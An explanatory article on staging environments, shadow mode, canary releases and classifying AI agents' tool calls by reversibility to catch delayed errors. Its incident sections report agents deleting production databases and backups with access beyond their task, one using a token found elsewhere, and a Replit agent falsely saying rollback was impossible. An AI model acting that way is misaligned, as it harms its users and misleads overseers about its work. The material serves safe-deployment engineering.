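# Staged rollout, canary release and shadow mode for catching delayed errors by AI agents

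## What a delayed agent error is and three ways to hold back its effects

Staging environments, shadow mode and canary releases introduce software gradually, so that its faults do little damage before someone finds them. Engineers developed these practices for websites and other online services. The same practices can hold back an AI agent's actions, but an agent's mistake may take days or weeks to come to light, whereas people usually notice a broken web page within minutes.

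An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code, changing records or sending messages. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, add that it reasons with some degree of autonomy and works toward a goal its user has set. Most current agents are built around a language model, which by itself only produces text and so acts through tools. The developer gives the model a list of functions, each with a name and a description of the inputs it needs. The model then writes a request, known as a tool call, that names one function and supplies its inputs. The surrounding program executes the request and returns the result, which the model reads before writing its next call. A single job can take dozens of tool calls.

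### An agent that handles invoices

Suppose a company's agent handles 1,000 supplier invoices a day. For each one, it reads the supplier's email, matches the invoice to the order, writes an entry in the ledger (the company's central record of its accounts), schedules the payment and replies to the supplier. The matching step is a standard bookkeeping check called the three-way match, which requires the purchase order, the record of goods received and the invoice to agree. *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for finance agents, includes questions about this check.

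The company is invented, but the access is realistic. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (2026), a trade press article, warns that a company which gives one AI access to its email, purchasing, ledger and payments can concentrate decades of financial controls in a single identity. Offices traditionally divide those jobs among several people, who can each notice the others' mistakes.

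Agents make accounting mistakes. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on tasks that accountants had written and solved, such as reconciling accounts and posting transactions. The best of the nine, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 56.4%. Booking a routine invoice is probably easier than most of those tasks, so the score doesn't measure the invoice agent's error rate. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes a failure that also applies to the invoice agent, in which a model might spot a discrepancy early in its work, then leave it out of the final journal entry or contradict it there. Anyone who later opened the ledger would see only the entry.

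### Why a mistake can stay hidden

When a self-driving car misses a stop sign, people usually know within seconds because a passenger shouts, another driver brakes hard, or the cars collide. There is no such immediate sign when the invoice agent books a delivery of laptops to the repairs account, since the entry balances and the supplier gets the right sum on time. Accountants may notice the mistake at the monthly close, when they finalise the month's books and wonder why repairs cost so much. Otherwise, an audit may uncover it, or nobody may ever find it.

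A delayed error is a mistake that nobody notices, or can notice, until well after the action. The detection delay is the time from the action until a person or system detects the mistake.

An agent's error can go unnoticed because there is no evidence of it yet or because nobody has checked the evidence. If the agent agrees in a reply to a delivery date that the warehouse later turns out to be unable to meet, that day's records may hold no sign of trouble, in which case checking them would not help. With a duplicate payment, the evidence exists as soon as the second invoice arrives, so the error can be caught as soon as someone checks.

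The delay can last a long time. Scottish public bodies take part in a data-matching exercise every two years, and Audit Scotland's *The National Fraud Initiative in Scotland 2026* (2026) reports that the latest round found 260 duplicate payments to suppliers, worth £1.1 million. Of these, 37 came from the previous round's matches, which the bodies had been slow to review. For the next round, according to Audit Scotland's *Counter fraud*, payment histories should cover at least three financial years, so some of the errors it finds could be that old. Yet the clues are easy to see. Audit Scotland's *National Fraud Initiative in Scotland 2026/27* (2026), a checklist for the participating bodies, lists the matches to follow up as those with the same invoice date and very similar invoice references. These are ordinary office errors unrelated to AI, but the invoice agent would work in the same kind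 of office, with the same gaps between checks.

The way agents work also hides errors, because each step builds on the one before. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes a coding agent that tried to move into a project folder at its second step. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent treated it as successful and began building a website in the wrong place. By step 6 it was treating its location as correct, and the first error message came at step 23. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found a similar pattern in the runs it examined, where an agent's accuracy per step never recovered after an error. Someone who monitors only whether the whole task succeeds learns of the failure at the end, since no intermediate step looks odd on its own.

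*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents longer delays. It describes 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant agent system, in which something failed while every automated indicator showed normal operation. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the agent recorded that it had finished a task in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, which it used for notes. The system reserved that filename for a control signal, and from then on every reply to the user was empty. People reading the system's output discovered roughly 70% of the silent failures, while its 4,286 unit tests (small automated checks of the code) caught almost none.

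Wu ran the system under study and wrote up only the silent incidents, so the figures don't measure how common such failures are. They also leave out failures that nobody has noticed yet, which may include those with the longest delays. Several of the incidents, including the 60-day one (a backup that kept failing), came from the software around the model rather than from the agent's decisions.

Wang and colleagues looked more broadly, at 695 publicly reported incidents. In 152 of them, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. That share describes incidents in public databases, and the researchers draw no conclusion from it about how often agents fail this way in use.

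### Three ways to hold back the effects

An effect commits when it reaches the outside world and nobody can withdraw it without leaving a trace. The invoice agent's reply commits as soon as the agent sends it. A scheduled payment commits only when the bank carries it out, and a ledger entry perhaps not until its figures go into a tax return. The time between an agent's action and its commit therefore varies a great deal from task to task. The three practices all delay the commit or limit how much of the work it affects, but they hold back different things.

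A staging environment is a copy of the working system where the agent can act without affecting any real system. The invoice agent gets a copy of the ledger, a test mailbox and a dummy connection to the bank. If it pays the same supplier forty times, no money moves.

In shadow mode, the agent runs on live inputs and a log records what it would do, while a person or an older system does the actual work. The practice comes from software testing. Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* describes sending the same live traffic to the current version and its intended successor, and collecting the successor's responses for comparison without returning them to users. For an agent, the responses to collect are its tool calls. The agent reads real email and looks up real orders, but when it tries to write to the ledger, the call is logged instead of executed, and a clerk books the invoice.

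A canary release lets the agent act for real on a small share of the work, say 50 of the 1,000 invoices. The company processes the other 950 the old way and uses them as a control group to compare with the canary's results. Google's *Canarying Releases* adds that the deployment is time-limited and includes an evaluation that helps decide whether to continue the rollout. The name comes from the caged canaries that coal miners took underground because the birds succumbed to dangerous gases before people did.

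| Step | Staging environment | Shadow mode | Canary release (50 of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the email | Old or invented messages | Live email | Live email for 50 invoices |
| Match the order | Copy of the order records | Live order records | Live order records for 50 |
| Write to the ledger | Agent writes to a copy | Agent's entry goes to a log; a clerk writes the real one | Agent writes 50 real entries, clerks 950 |
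| Schedule the payment | Dummy bank connection | Log only; a clerk schedules it | Agent schedules 50 real payments |
| Reply to the supplier | Test mailbox | Log only; a clerk replies | Agent sends 50 real replies |

From left to right, more of the agent's mistakes have real consequences. More of them can also come to light without anyone searching, because people find some errors through their consequences. A supplier whose payment never arrives will write in. In a staging environment, no supplier is waiting for money, so the error stays in the copy until somebody looks for it. Shadow mode is in between, because a clerk also enters the same invoice within hours, and wherever the clerk's entry differs from the agent's, one of the two may be wrong.

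A canary release limits the number of mistakes but does not change how long they take to detect. In Google's example, a release fails 20% of the requests it receives, so giving it only 5% of the traffic results in an overall failure rate of 1%. The example assumes that finding the fault and withdrawing the release take about as long with 5% of the traffic as with all of it. Similarly, suppose an agent books one in a hundred invoices to the wrong account and nobody notices for a month of 21 working days. If it handles all 1,000 invoices a day, it makes 210 wrong entries. If it handles 50 a day, it still makes about ten wrong entries in the real accounts.

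A staged rollout is a widening series of such releases, for instance 50 invoices a day, then 200, then all 1,000, where each stage begins only after the last has passed its checks. (*Canary Release* (2014), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, gives "phased rollout" as another name for the canary itself, so usage varies.) If a check fails, the company returns to the previous version, which is called a rollback. For a website, this can be enough to fix the problem, and *Canary Release* describes it as simply rerouting users to the old version. For the invoice agent, a rollback stops new mistakes but doesn't correct earlier ones, such as the laptops recorded in the repairs account or money sent to the wrong supplier.

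### New versions, wider permissions and software the agent wrote

A company can roll out two things in stages. One is a new version of the agent, with a new model or new instructions, that does the same job as the old version. The other is wider permission for the same agent to act. The invoice agent might begin by drafting ledger entries for a clerk to approve, then write them itself, then schedule payments under £500, and only later schedule payments of any size.

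GitHub's *Safe Rollout* describes a permission ladder for automated workflows. A workflow first only reports, then previews the writes it would make, then writes to a safe target outside production, and finally writes to the live system. GitHub's labels can mislead, because it uses "staged" for the preview, which is close to shadow mode as defined above, and "shadow evaluation" for the writes to a safe target, which is closer to a staging environment. The preview shows whether the workflow's decisions are sensible, and writing to a safe target shows whether its writes work.

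Changing one thing at a time makes it easier to find the cause of an error. If the company switches to a new model in the same week that it first lets the agent schedule payments, and duplicate payments start to appear, it cannot easily tell which change to reverse. The company also gave the agent permission to make payments based on one version's record. A new version that inherits the permission has no such record, even if it scores better on every benchmark.

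Errors in software that an agent wrote are a separate matter. Wang and colleagues include a case in which the coding agent of Lovable, a service that builds apps, wrote a login check that blocked the people it should have admitted and admitted those it should have blocked. More than 170 apps went out with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. This was a delayed error, but it was in code, which people can review and test before it reaches real users and replace with a corrected release. Ordinary release practice already covers such errors, though in Lovable's case no step before publication caught the flaw.

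The same collection includes a case in which a Cursor coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. The agent's own action caused the harm, so a review of the code it had written would not have prevented it.

### When the hold is long enough

Release practice for ordinary software assumes that faults show quickly. *Canary Release* describes a canary as finishing in minutes or hours. Google points out that a team which releases daily cannot let a canary run for a week if it runs only one at a time. In its worked example, Google prefers to watch error codes and response times, which suit a web service. A two-hour canary of the invoice agent would reveal a broken connection to the bank, but not that the laptops had been entered in the wrong account, because a ledger accepts such an entry as readily as a correct one.

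Holding effects back helps only if the error shows up, or someone checks and finds it, before the hold ends. An agent whose mistakes surface at the monthly close will pass a canary that runs from the 3rd to the 17th of the month, and the company will then give it the other 950 invoices. The company could catch the mistakes by running the canary past the close, or by having an accountant check all 50 entries the next morning, which would cut the detection delay to a day.

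How long a company must delay payments to catch duplicates depends on how often it checks for them. If it schedules payments 30 days ahead and compares new invoices with older ones by date and reference each evening, it has weeks to cancel a duplicate. If it makes the same comparison only every two years, it would have to hold payments for longer than any supplier would accept.

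## Sorting an agent's actions by whether their effects can wait

How long a company can hold an effect back depends on the action, so preparing an agent for deployment starts with an inventory. Someone lists every tool the agent can call, works out what each call changes and who will see the change, and puts each action into one of four classes:

- An action with no outside effect changes nothing that other people or systems rely on. Looking up a purchase order is usually one.
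- A holdable effect can wait before it commits, or it happens where the company can still restore the earlier state exactly. A payment scheduled for the 30th is holdable until the bank carries it out.
- A compensable effect commits at once, but a later action, known as a compensating action, can offset it at an acceptable cost. A refund offsets an overcharge, although both stay on the customer's statement.
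- A final effect commits at once, and nothing the company does afterwards makes up for it. If the agent emails one supplier's bank details to another, the recipient goes on knowing them.

An action's class depends on what the agent does with a tool and where. For example, an agent's edit to a private copy of a file can be held back, but its edit to a public web page may be final. An unfamiliar action should count as final until someone has looked into it. Waghmare and Sufi's software for classifying agents' tool calls, described in *Can You Undo It?* (2026), similarly puts any call it doesn't recognise in the strictest class.

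### Crashes, cancelled seats and repaired mail servers

The classes draw on older work on recovering computer systems after failures. A program that runs for days can save its state at intervals and, after a crash, restart from the last saved copy. This technique, called rollback recovery, works as long as everything the program has affected can also be returned to its earlier state. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues (2002) note in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* that a printer cannot undo printing a character, and a cash machine cannot recover the money it has dispensed. They model the outside world as one more process, which receives messages but can never roll back.

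Suppose a cash machine pays out £100, crashes before it has saved the withdrawal, and restarts from an earlier copy in which the £100 is still in the account. The customer has the money, but the bank has no record of the withdrawal. To prevent this, before releasing any output, the system must make sure it can recover the state that produced it, whatever fails later. Researchers call this the output commit problem. The solution delays the output until the record is safe.

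An agent's actions raise the same problem, but it is harder to know when to release them. Elnozahy and colleagues consider processes that fail by stopping, so their output can be released once the right records are saved. An agent that misreads an invoice keeps working, and even a perfect record of its state contains the mistake. The company wants to know that the decision was right before the payment goes out, but finding out can take weeks.

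When output can't wait, the alternative is to offset it afterwards. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses the problem of long database jobs locking records that other jobs need. It splits a long job into short steps, T1 to Tn, and gives each step a compensating step, C1, C2 and so on. The whole sequence is called a saga. Either all the steps finish, or the system runs the compensating steps for the completed ones in reverse order. For example, if a saga stops after T3, the system runs C3, C2 and C1.

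Compensation does not always restore the old state. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's airline example, one step reserves a seat on a flight and its compensating step cancels the reservation. The compensating step has to subtract one from the current number of reservations rather than write back the old number, because other customers may have booked or cancelled in the meantime. The two also considered actions that are harder to undo. A second letter can explain a mistake in the first, and a message to the bank can stop a cheque, but they doubted that anything could compensate for firing a missile.

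A saga's guarantee covers jobs that stop partway. People usually discover a delayed error after the job has finished successfully, when nothing triggers the compensating steps. To correct such an error a month later, the company must still have both the compensating step and the information that step requires, such as the payment reference.

*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an email server designed for mistakes that people discover later. An administrator could rewind the server to a time before the mistake, repair it, and then bring it back to the present by replaying what users had done since. If the administrator had set up a spam filter wrongly, the replay would deliver the lost messages through the corrected filter.

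Users had already seen the faulty system's output, and the repair could contradict it. For example, a message that someone read on Tuesday might disappear after Wednesday's repair. For most such inconsistencies, the server put an apology and explanation in the user's mailbox. If a user had deleted a message because of its contents and the repair then changed them, the system would typically cancel the deletion, notify the user and let them decide what to do.

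Brown and Patterson also used a short holding window. When the server couldn't deliver a message, it typically waited four hours before sending the final failure notice, which gave the administrator time to fix a wrong setting. Once the sender had received that notice, the server would not deliver the message during a replay, because the sender might already have sent it again or telephoned instead.

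### Holding and undoing an agent's tool calls

Several recent systems apply these ideas to agents. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. The software lets the reservations go through immediately because the agent can cancel them, sometimes for a fee. It intercepts the email, tells the agent it is queued, and sends it only when the whole group of actions is ready to commit. If the flight booking fails, the software cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

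In a test of such irreversible messages, Atomix blocked all 500 that it should have blocked and released all 500 valid ones. This result depends on someone having classified the email tool correctly beforehand. Atomix doesn't verify that an email is accurate, but a company can add its own check before release.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds back more of the work. It makes the agent's file changes in a shadow copy and puts the agent's outgoing messages in an outbox. The agent sees its pending changes when it rereads the files, so it can carry on as if they had already taken effect. At the end of the task, the system checks all the steps together before it releases anything.

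Checking the steps together matters because each can look harmless on its own. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret access key, summarises the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Reading the log and sending the message are both ordinary steps, but the summary may carry the key into the message. Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows with risks of this kind. Without protection, the agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. Versions of existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45.

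The researchers designed the workflows around risks that develop over several steps, so the comparison favours a system that checks several steps together. Cordon also checks for policy violations, such as a leaked secret or a mass deletion, but a laptop delivery in the repairs account doesn't violate any such policy.

Undoing an action also takes preparation. *CoAgent* (2026) gives the example of a command that deletes a database and leaves nothing to rebuild it from. Its tools work in three parts. The first saves whatever an undo would need, the second acts, and the third can restore the earlier state. The system clears the saved material when the agent's session commits, so an error discovered the following week can no longer be undone this way. External email and payments have no undo part, and the system holds them until every agent ahead in the order has committed.

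*POLAR* (2026) describes two more systems. SagaLLM writes the compensating actions while it plans the workflow, and STRATUS keeps a stack of executed actions that a separate undo agent can reverse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it covered.

The same survey recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. This would especially help with delayed errors. If an accountant discovers in March that a supplier's record has been wrong since January, they can follow the links to every payment and email that relied on it.

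Most of these systems hold effects for the length of a task or session, which may be minutes. A company that wants to catch delayed errors can use the same outbox, but it has to choose a much longer wait and decide who checks the contents in the meantime.

### Assigning a class to each tool

Many tools come with hints about their effects. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a developer mark a tool as read-only, as destructive or as reaching the outside world. Its specification warns against relying on these hints unless they come from a trusted source. Waghmare and Sufi used a fixed rule to convert the hints into classes, then compared these with their own labels for 481 tools. The two differed for 118 tools, and for 20 of those the hints would have let the agent proceed where the labels required a person's approval.

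Their labels are also open to dispute. They drafted the labels with AI assistance, and when Sufi reviewed a sample, again with AI assistance, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were stricter. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. A company can write such assumptions beside the class, for example "holdable, because the nightly backup keeps deleted files for 30 days". Anyone who later shortens the backup period can then see that the class has to change.

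Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The agent, or whoever it acts for, must be able to write that state back without another person's help. Finally, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed version. A detailed log may meet only the first condition.

An undo is worth testing before anyone relies on it. Waghmare and Sufi tried several undo methods on small test files and databases. Restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased what a colleague had written since. Merging the saved copy with the current one kept the colleague's work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for someone to sort out. The airline's seat count had the same problem, which gets worse with time because a month of other people's work may depend on the agent's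 edit.

Compensating actions deserve similar suspicion. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) calls compensation useful but weaker than prevention for irreversible payments, messages, disclosures and physical actions. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes an undo dialog that marks the effects it can't reverse. Without those marks, a user might press "undo" and assume that a sent email had been recalled.

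A better model may make fewer mistakes, but it doesn't make them easier to reverse, so an action's class stays the same. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) note that a better planner cannot unsend a delivered email and a more capable model cannot reverse a settled payment. They conclude that the way to reduce the problem is to change the tools or postpone the irreversible steps. To make a final effect holdable, a company can replace a tool that deletes files with one that moves them to a bin, or give the agent a tool that saves drafts instead of one that sends messages.

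### Comparing the holding window with the detection delay

The holding window is the longest a company can acceptably delay an action's effect. A hold has to last longer than the detection delay, so the inventory should list the holding window and detection delay for each action.

The time available to undo an action is often shorter than it first appears, because a single action can depend on several services. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that online services offer an undo for each call and state its deadline. A service that calls others would pass on the earliest deadline among them. If a company books a trip with a hotel that allows free cancellation for a week and an airline that allows it for a day, the company has one day to undo the whole trip for free.

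The detection delay usually varies from error to error. Suppose a company makes 20 wrong payments a year, and its checks reveal 12 of them within a week, another five within a month and the last three at the annual audit. A one-week hold would let it stop 12, and a 30-day hold would let it stop 17. Stopping the other three would require a hold of up to a year.

The times below are rough estimates for an ordinary company, and contracts and software will change them.

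| Task | Holding window | Detection delay | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code on a branch (a separate working copy) | Weeks, until someone merges it into the main version | Minutes if a test fails; months for a rare bug | Hold; test and review before merging |
| Database migration (a change to the database's structure) | Days on a copy; minutes on the live system, until users add new data | Minutes if a query fails; weeks if a rarely used field is wrong | Rehearse on a copy and keep the old data; final once the old data are gone |
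| Ledger entry | Until the monthly close | Up to a month, or until an audit | Hold, and check before the close; later, compensate with a correcting entry |
| Email | Minutes to hours | Days to weeks | Treat as final; a hold catches only what a quick check can find |
| Bank payment | Until the due date, often 30 days | A day with a nightly duplicate check; possibly years without one | Hold until the due date and check nightly |
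| Securities trade | Seconds, because the price moves | Seconds for a wrong quantity; months for a poor choice | Treat as final; an opposite trade may cost any amount |
| File deletion | As long as a bin or backup keeps a copy, often 30 days | Until someone needs the file, perhaps a year | Hold, and keep rarely used files longer |
| Published text | Hours to days as a draft | Minutes to weeks after publication | Hold as a draft; a later correction compensates only in part |
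| Hotel booking | None, though cancellation may be free for days or weeks | Often the day of travel | Compensate; ask the traveller to check before the cancellation deadline |
| Phone call | None | Seconds to weeks | Final |

When the delay is longer than the window, the company can try to lengthen the window, for example by keeping deleted files for a year instead of a month, though this uses more storage. It can also try to shorten the delay, for example by asking the traveller to confirm the dates on the day of booking. Neither works for the phone call, because the other person hears each sentence as the agent speaks it.

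Holding also creates a backlog that grows with the volume of work. If an agent schedules 1,000 payments every working day and the company holds each for 30 days, about 21,000 payments are waiting at any time. The agent has to take them into account, or it may treat an invoice as still unpaid and schedule the payment again.

### An email whose mistake shows weeks later

Researchers disagree about how to classify a sent email. Zhai and colleagues count it as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, while Mohammadi and colleagues count it as irreversible. The right class probably depends on the email's content, since a correction can fix a wrong meeting time if it arrives before the meeting but can't undo the leak of a list of salaries.

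When the invoice agent accepts a delivery date, the company can hold the reply for only an hour or two, because the supplier expects an answer the same day. The mistake shows three weeks later, when a lorry arrives and the warehouse has no room for it. During the hold, someone may notice a wrong name or a missing attachment, but waiting does not reveal the problem with the date.

Even a three-week hold wouldn't catch some errors, because only the recipient's reaction reveals them. If the agent misunderstood the supplier's question, the first sign may be a puzzled reply, which can't arrive until the company sends the email.

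The company can instead look for the cause of the error before the reply goes out. Comparing the proposed date with the warehouse's calendar takes seconds. If the calendar already shows that the warehouse is full, this check catches the error within the holding window rather than three weeks later.

It can also split the message and delay only part of it. When a first delivery attempt failed, Brown and Patterson's server immediately told the sender that it had failed and that the server would keep trying, and held back only the final notice. The invoice agent could reply at once that the company has received the question and will confirm the date tomorrow. That reply commits the company to very little, so it can go out immediately, while the message confirming the date is held for the warehouse manager.

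### A query that gives information away

Most lookups have no outside effect, but some tools that appear only to read can also write. A database command beginning with SELECT normally retrieves data, but Waghmare and Sufi warn that it may not be read-only, since it can call functions that do other things. During their review, the AI assistant recommended the read-only class for a browser search tool and missed an option that saves the results to a file.

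A query can also disclose information. If the agent pastes a customer's name and illness into a public search engine, no record changes, but the search company now has both. Fetching a web page can have the same effect, because the address may contain data that the site's owner can read in the server's logs. Nobody can withdraw the information afterwards, so a query that discloses it is a final action.

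A web search can disclose what the agent read earlier, so Waghmare and Sufi track the whole session. Once the agent has read data, their software assigns the strictest class to any call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list.

They tested this rule on recorded runs from two benchmarks, some of which contained attacks that planted instructions in material the agent would read. In 29 of the successful attacks, they could identify the action that served the attacker. The session rule would have held all 29 actions for approval, while a simple rule that required approval only for writes would have held 18. The session rule would have caught the other 11 because it treats web retrieval as a possible leak. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the session rule required 1,904 approvals, nine more than the simple rule.

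The recorded agents all used one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and no agent ran with the rule in force. The test used deliberate attacks, and an honest mistake could send data through other channels. Still, keeping web requests out of the harmless class once an agent has read private data is worth nine extra approvals in more than a thousand runs.

### How often agents take irreversible actions

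The number of final actions an agent takes matters as much as the number of tools that allow them. Waghmare and Sufi put 115 of the 536 tools they examined, or 21%, in their strictest class. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) instead measured tool use, using the company's model Claude to label a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through Anthropic's public API. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way.

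The two percentages are compatible, because an agent may read a hundred files for every message it sends. The classifications also differ, so the gap between 21% and 0.8% doesn't measure how rarely agents use the riskier tools.

Claude could judge a call only by its context, which might show a command to delete a folder but not whether a backup existed, or a trade but not whether the market was simulated. For privacy reasons, Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand, though it checked the labels against internal data where it could. Anthropic also had no reliable way to link calls into sessions, so Claude judged each call separately. An agent that read a secret, summarised it and then sent the summary would appear as unrelated calls.

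Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. Sampling by call gives extra weight to work that takes many calls, such as repeated file edits, and most of a coding agent's edits can be held. An agent that books travel or answers customers probably takes final actions more often. The mix of actions may also have changed since the study, which covered late 2025 and early 2026. The Resilient Cyber newsletter article *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites UK AI Security Institute research in which tools that take actions grew from 27% to 65% of agents' tool use within 16 months.

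The figure for human involvement is an upper bound. When Anthropic's researchers checked Claude's labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it labeled a call as having no human involved, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. A conversation can contain a person's words, such as a message the agent is moderating, without that person supervising anything. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls in the simplest tasks to 67% in the most complex.

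A small share of calls can still affect a large share of tasks. If each call has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, independently of the others, the probability that a task of 100 calls includes at least one irreversible action is

1 − (1 − 0.008)^100 ≈ 0.55,

or 55%. For a task of 20 calls it is 15%, and for one of 300 calls it is 91%.

The calls are probably not independent, because irreversible actions cluster in certain kinds of work. A coding agent may make thousands of edits without sending anything, while an agent that contacts customers sends a message in every job. If every task had 100 calls, 0.8% would mean an average of 0.8 irreversible actions per task. The same average could come from one irreversible action in each of 80% of tasks or ten in each of 8%.

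A company can find the figure for its own agent by counting jobs, not individual calls, in its logs. If the invoice agent makes 20 calls per invoice and the last one always emails a reply, every job sends an email even though only 5% of the calls do.

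## Testing in a staging environment and on recorded work

A company can first test an agent where even normally irreversible actions have no consequences. In a staging environment, the invoice agent can pay a bill twice or email one supplier's bank details to another, and the company can examine the result, reset the environment and try again. The company can also replay recorded work by giving past jobs to a new version of the agent and examining what it does with them.

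### Building a copy where writes do not count

The invoice agent's staging environment needs test accounts, a copy of the company's databases, stand-ins for outside services such as the bank, and its own credentials (passwords and access keys).

A copy of the real records makes a better test than invented data, which rarely contain awkward cases such as two suppliers with almost the same name. One way to get a copy is to restore last night's backup as a new database. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by Alexey Grigorev, describes a scheduled job that does this every night in 20 to 30 minutes, runs a simple query to check that the copy works, and deletes the previous day's copy. Grigorev keeps the copy partly in case the live database fails, but a company could also use one for staging. Some database services offer branches instead. A branch shares the original's data at first and stores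 only later changes, so creating one can take seconds even for a large database.

A supplier list copied into staging still contains real email addresses, so the test mail server should deliver every message to one test mailbox, whatever address the agent puts on it.

The test needs a stand-in for the bank, a program that accepts payment requests and answers as the bank would but moves no money. Software testers call such programs test doubles. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, argue that test doubles for agents should also reproduce the effects of a tool's description, which influences the agent's reasoning. The stand-in should also fail sometimes. If the bank accepts a payment but its reply gets lost, an agent that tries again may pay twice. Testers won't see this error if the stand-in always replies.

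Separate credentials matter most, because they still protect the live systems when another part of the setup is wrong. If someone enters the live ledger's address by mistake, the ledger rejects the staging password.

After each test, someone should check the copied ledger, since the agent may report success even if the entry is wrong. Each test also needs several runs, because a language model can respond differently to identical input. Huo and colleagues point out that an unchanged agent may pass a test in one run and fail it in the next. If an agent books a certain invoice wrongly in one run out of ten, a single run has a 10% chance of showing the mistake, while ten runs have a 65% chance of showing it at least once.

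Staging can shorten some detection delays. The company can run a month of invoices through the staging copy in an afternoon and then do the monthly close there, so the accountants would find the laptops in the repairs account that same day. Reactions from outside the company are harder to get early, because a simulation includes a supplier's complaint about a missing payment only if someone has programmed it in.

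### What each step of GitHub's ladder tests

The third step on GitHub's permission ladder is a staging environment, although GitHub calls it "shadow evaluation". For example, a workflow that closes duplicate bug reports in a repository (a project's store of code and related records) would at first only report the duplicates it finds. In the second step, the preview, it would list the exact changes it would make, such as closing report 214 as a duplicate of report 198. In the third, it would close reports in a disposable repository, and in the fourth, it would close them in the live one.

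The preview is usually enough when the main risk is poor judgement, since maintainers can read the proposed changes and disagree. GitHub recommends the disposable target when several runs might collide, when the workflow writes across repositories, or when maintainers need to inspect the resulting state. For example, two copies of the invoice agent might pick up the same email at the same moment. Each preview would show one correct ledger entry, and the duplicate would appear only after both copies had written to the ledger.

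Two of GitHub's design rules help with delayed errors. One is to save the workflow's prediction at the time of the decision, so nobody has to reconstruct it from logs later. The other is to record where each later correction came from, including whether a person or a program made it, because an edit doesn't always mean the original was wrong. An accountant who later moves an entry to another account may be fixing a mistake or following a new policy.

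GitHub also advises keeping the test target thin and temporary and treating production as the authoritative record. Its example layout has one repository for live work, another for predictions, corrections and reports, and a third that receives writes during the rollout.

### When test work reaches the live system

A staging environment protects live systems only if the agent cannot get out of it. In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a service for building and hosting apps, deleted live data from an app that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building. Fortune (2025) quoted Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying that the agent had been "in development" and that such a deletion should never be possible. But according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit at the time used the same database for previews, testing and production, so the agent had no separate copy to work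 on. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible.

A separate development database would have prevented the deletion, and Replit began providing one automatically. According to Replit's documentation, the agent's sessions and the published app look up the database address under the same name but get different addresses. Since December 2025, Replit has also run development databases on its own infrastructure, while production databases run on Neon, a separate service.

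In February 2026, Grigorev lost a live system because two projects shared one setup in Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records everything it manages in a state file. He had added a new website to the setup that already ran his course platform, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent, Claude Code, had advised him to keep the two separate.

Grigorev had also changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without the file, Terraform began to create everything again. He stopped it and asked the agent to remove the duplicates. The agent unpacked the old state file, which listed the live course platform, and used Terraform to destroy everything listed there. This deleted two and a half years of student submissions and the automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the platform, found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours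 later.

A separate Terraform setup, with credentials for the new site only, would have kept the agent from reaching the course platform. Grigorev has since considered using separate Amazon accounts for development and production. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026), he said he hoped others would learn from his mistakes.

The nine-second deletion by a Cursor agent, mentioned earlier, also began in staging. It happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the agent had a credentials problem in the staging environment and tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token it found elsewhere in the company's files, and later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it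 could also delete production data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours.

A token limited to the staging environment would have stopped this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab, writing for the hosting company Railway, explains that such tokens already existed, but the one used here covered the whole account, and the process for creating tokens did not make the difference obvious. Railway later recovered the data. Its dashboard had always delayed deletions for 48 hours, but deletions requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway now delays both for 48 hours.

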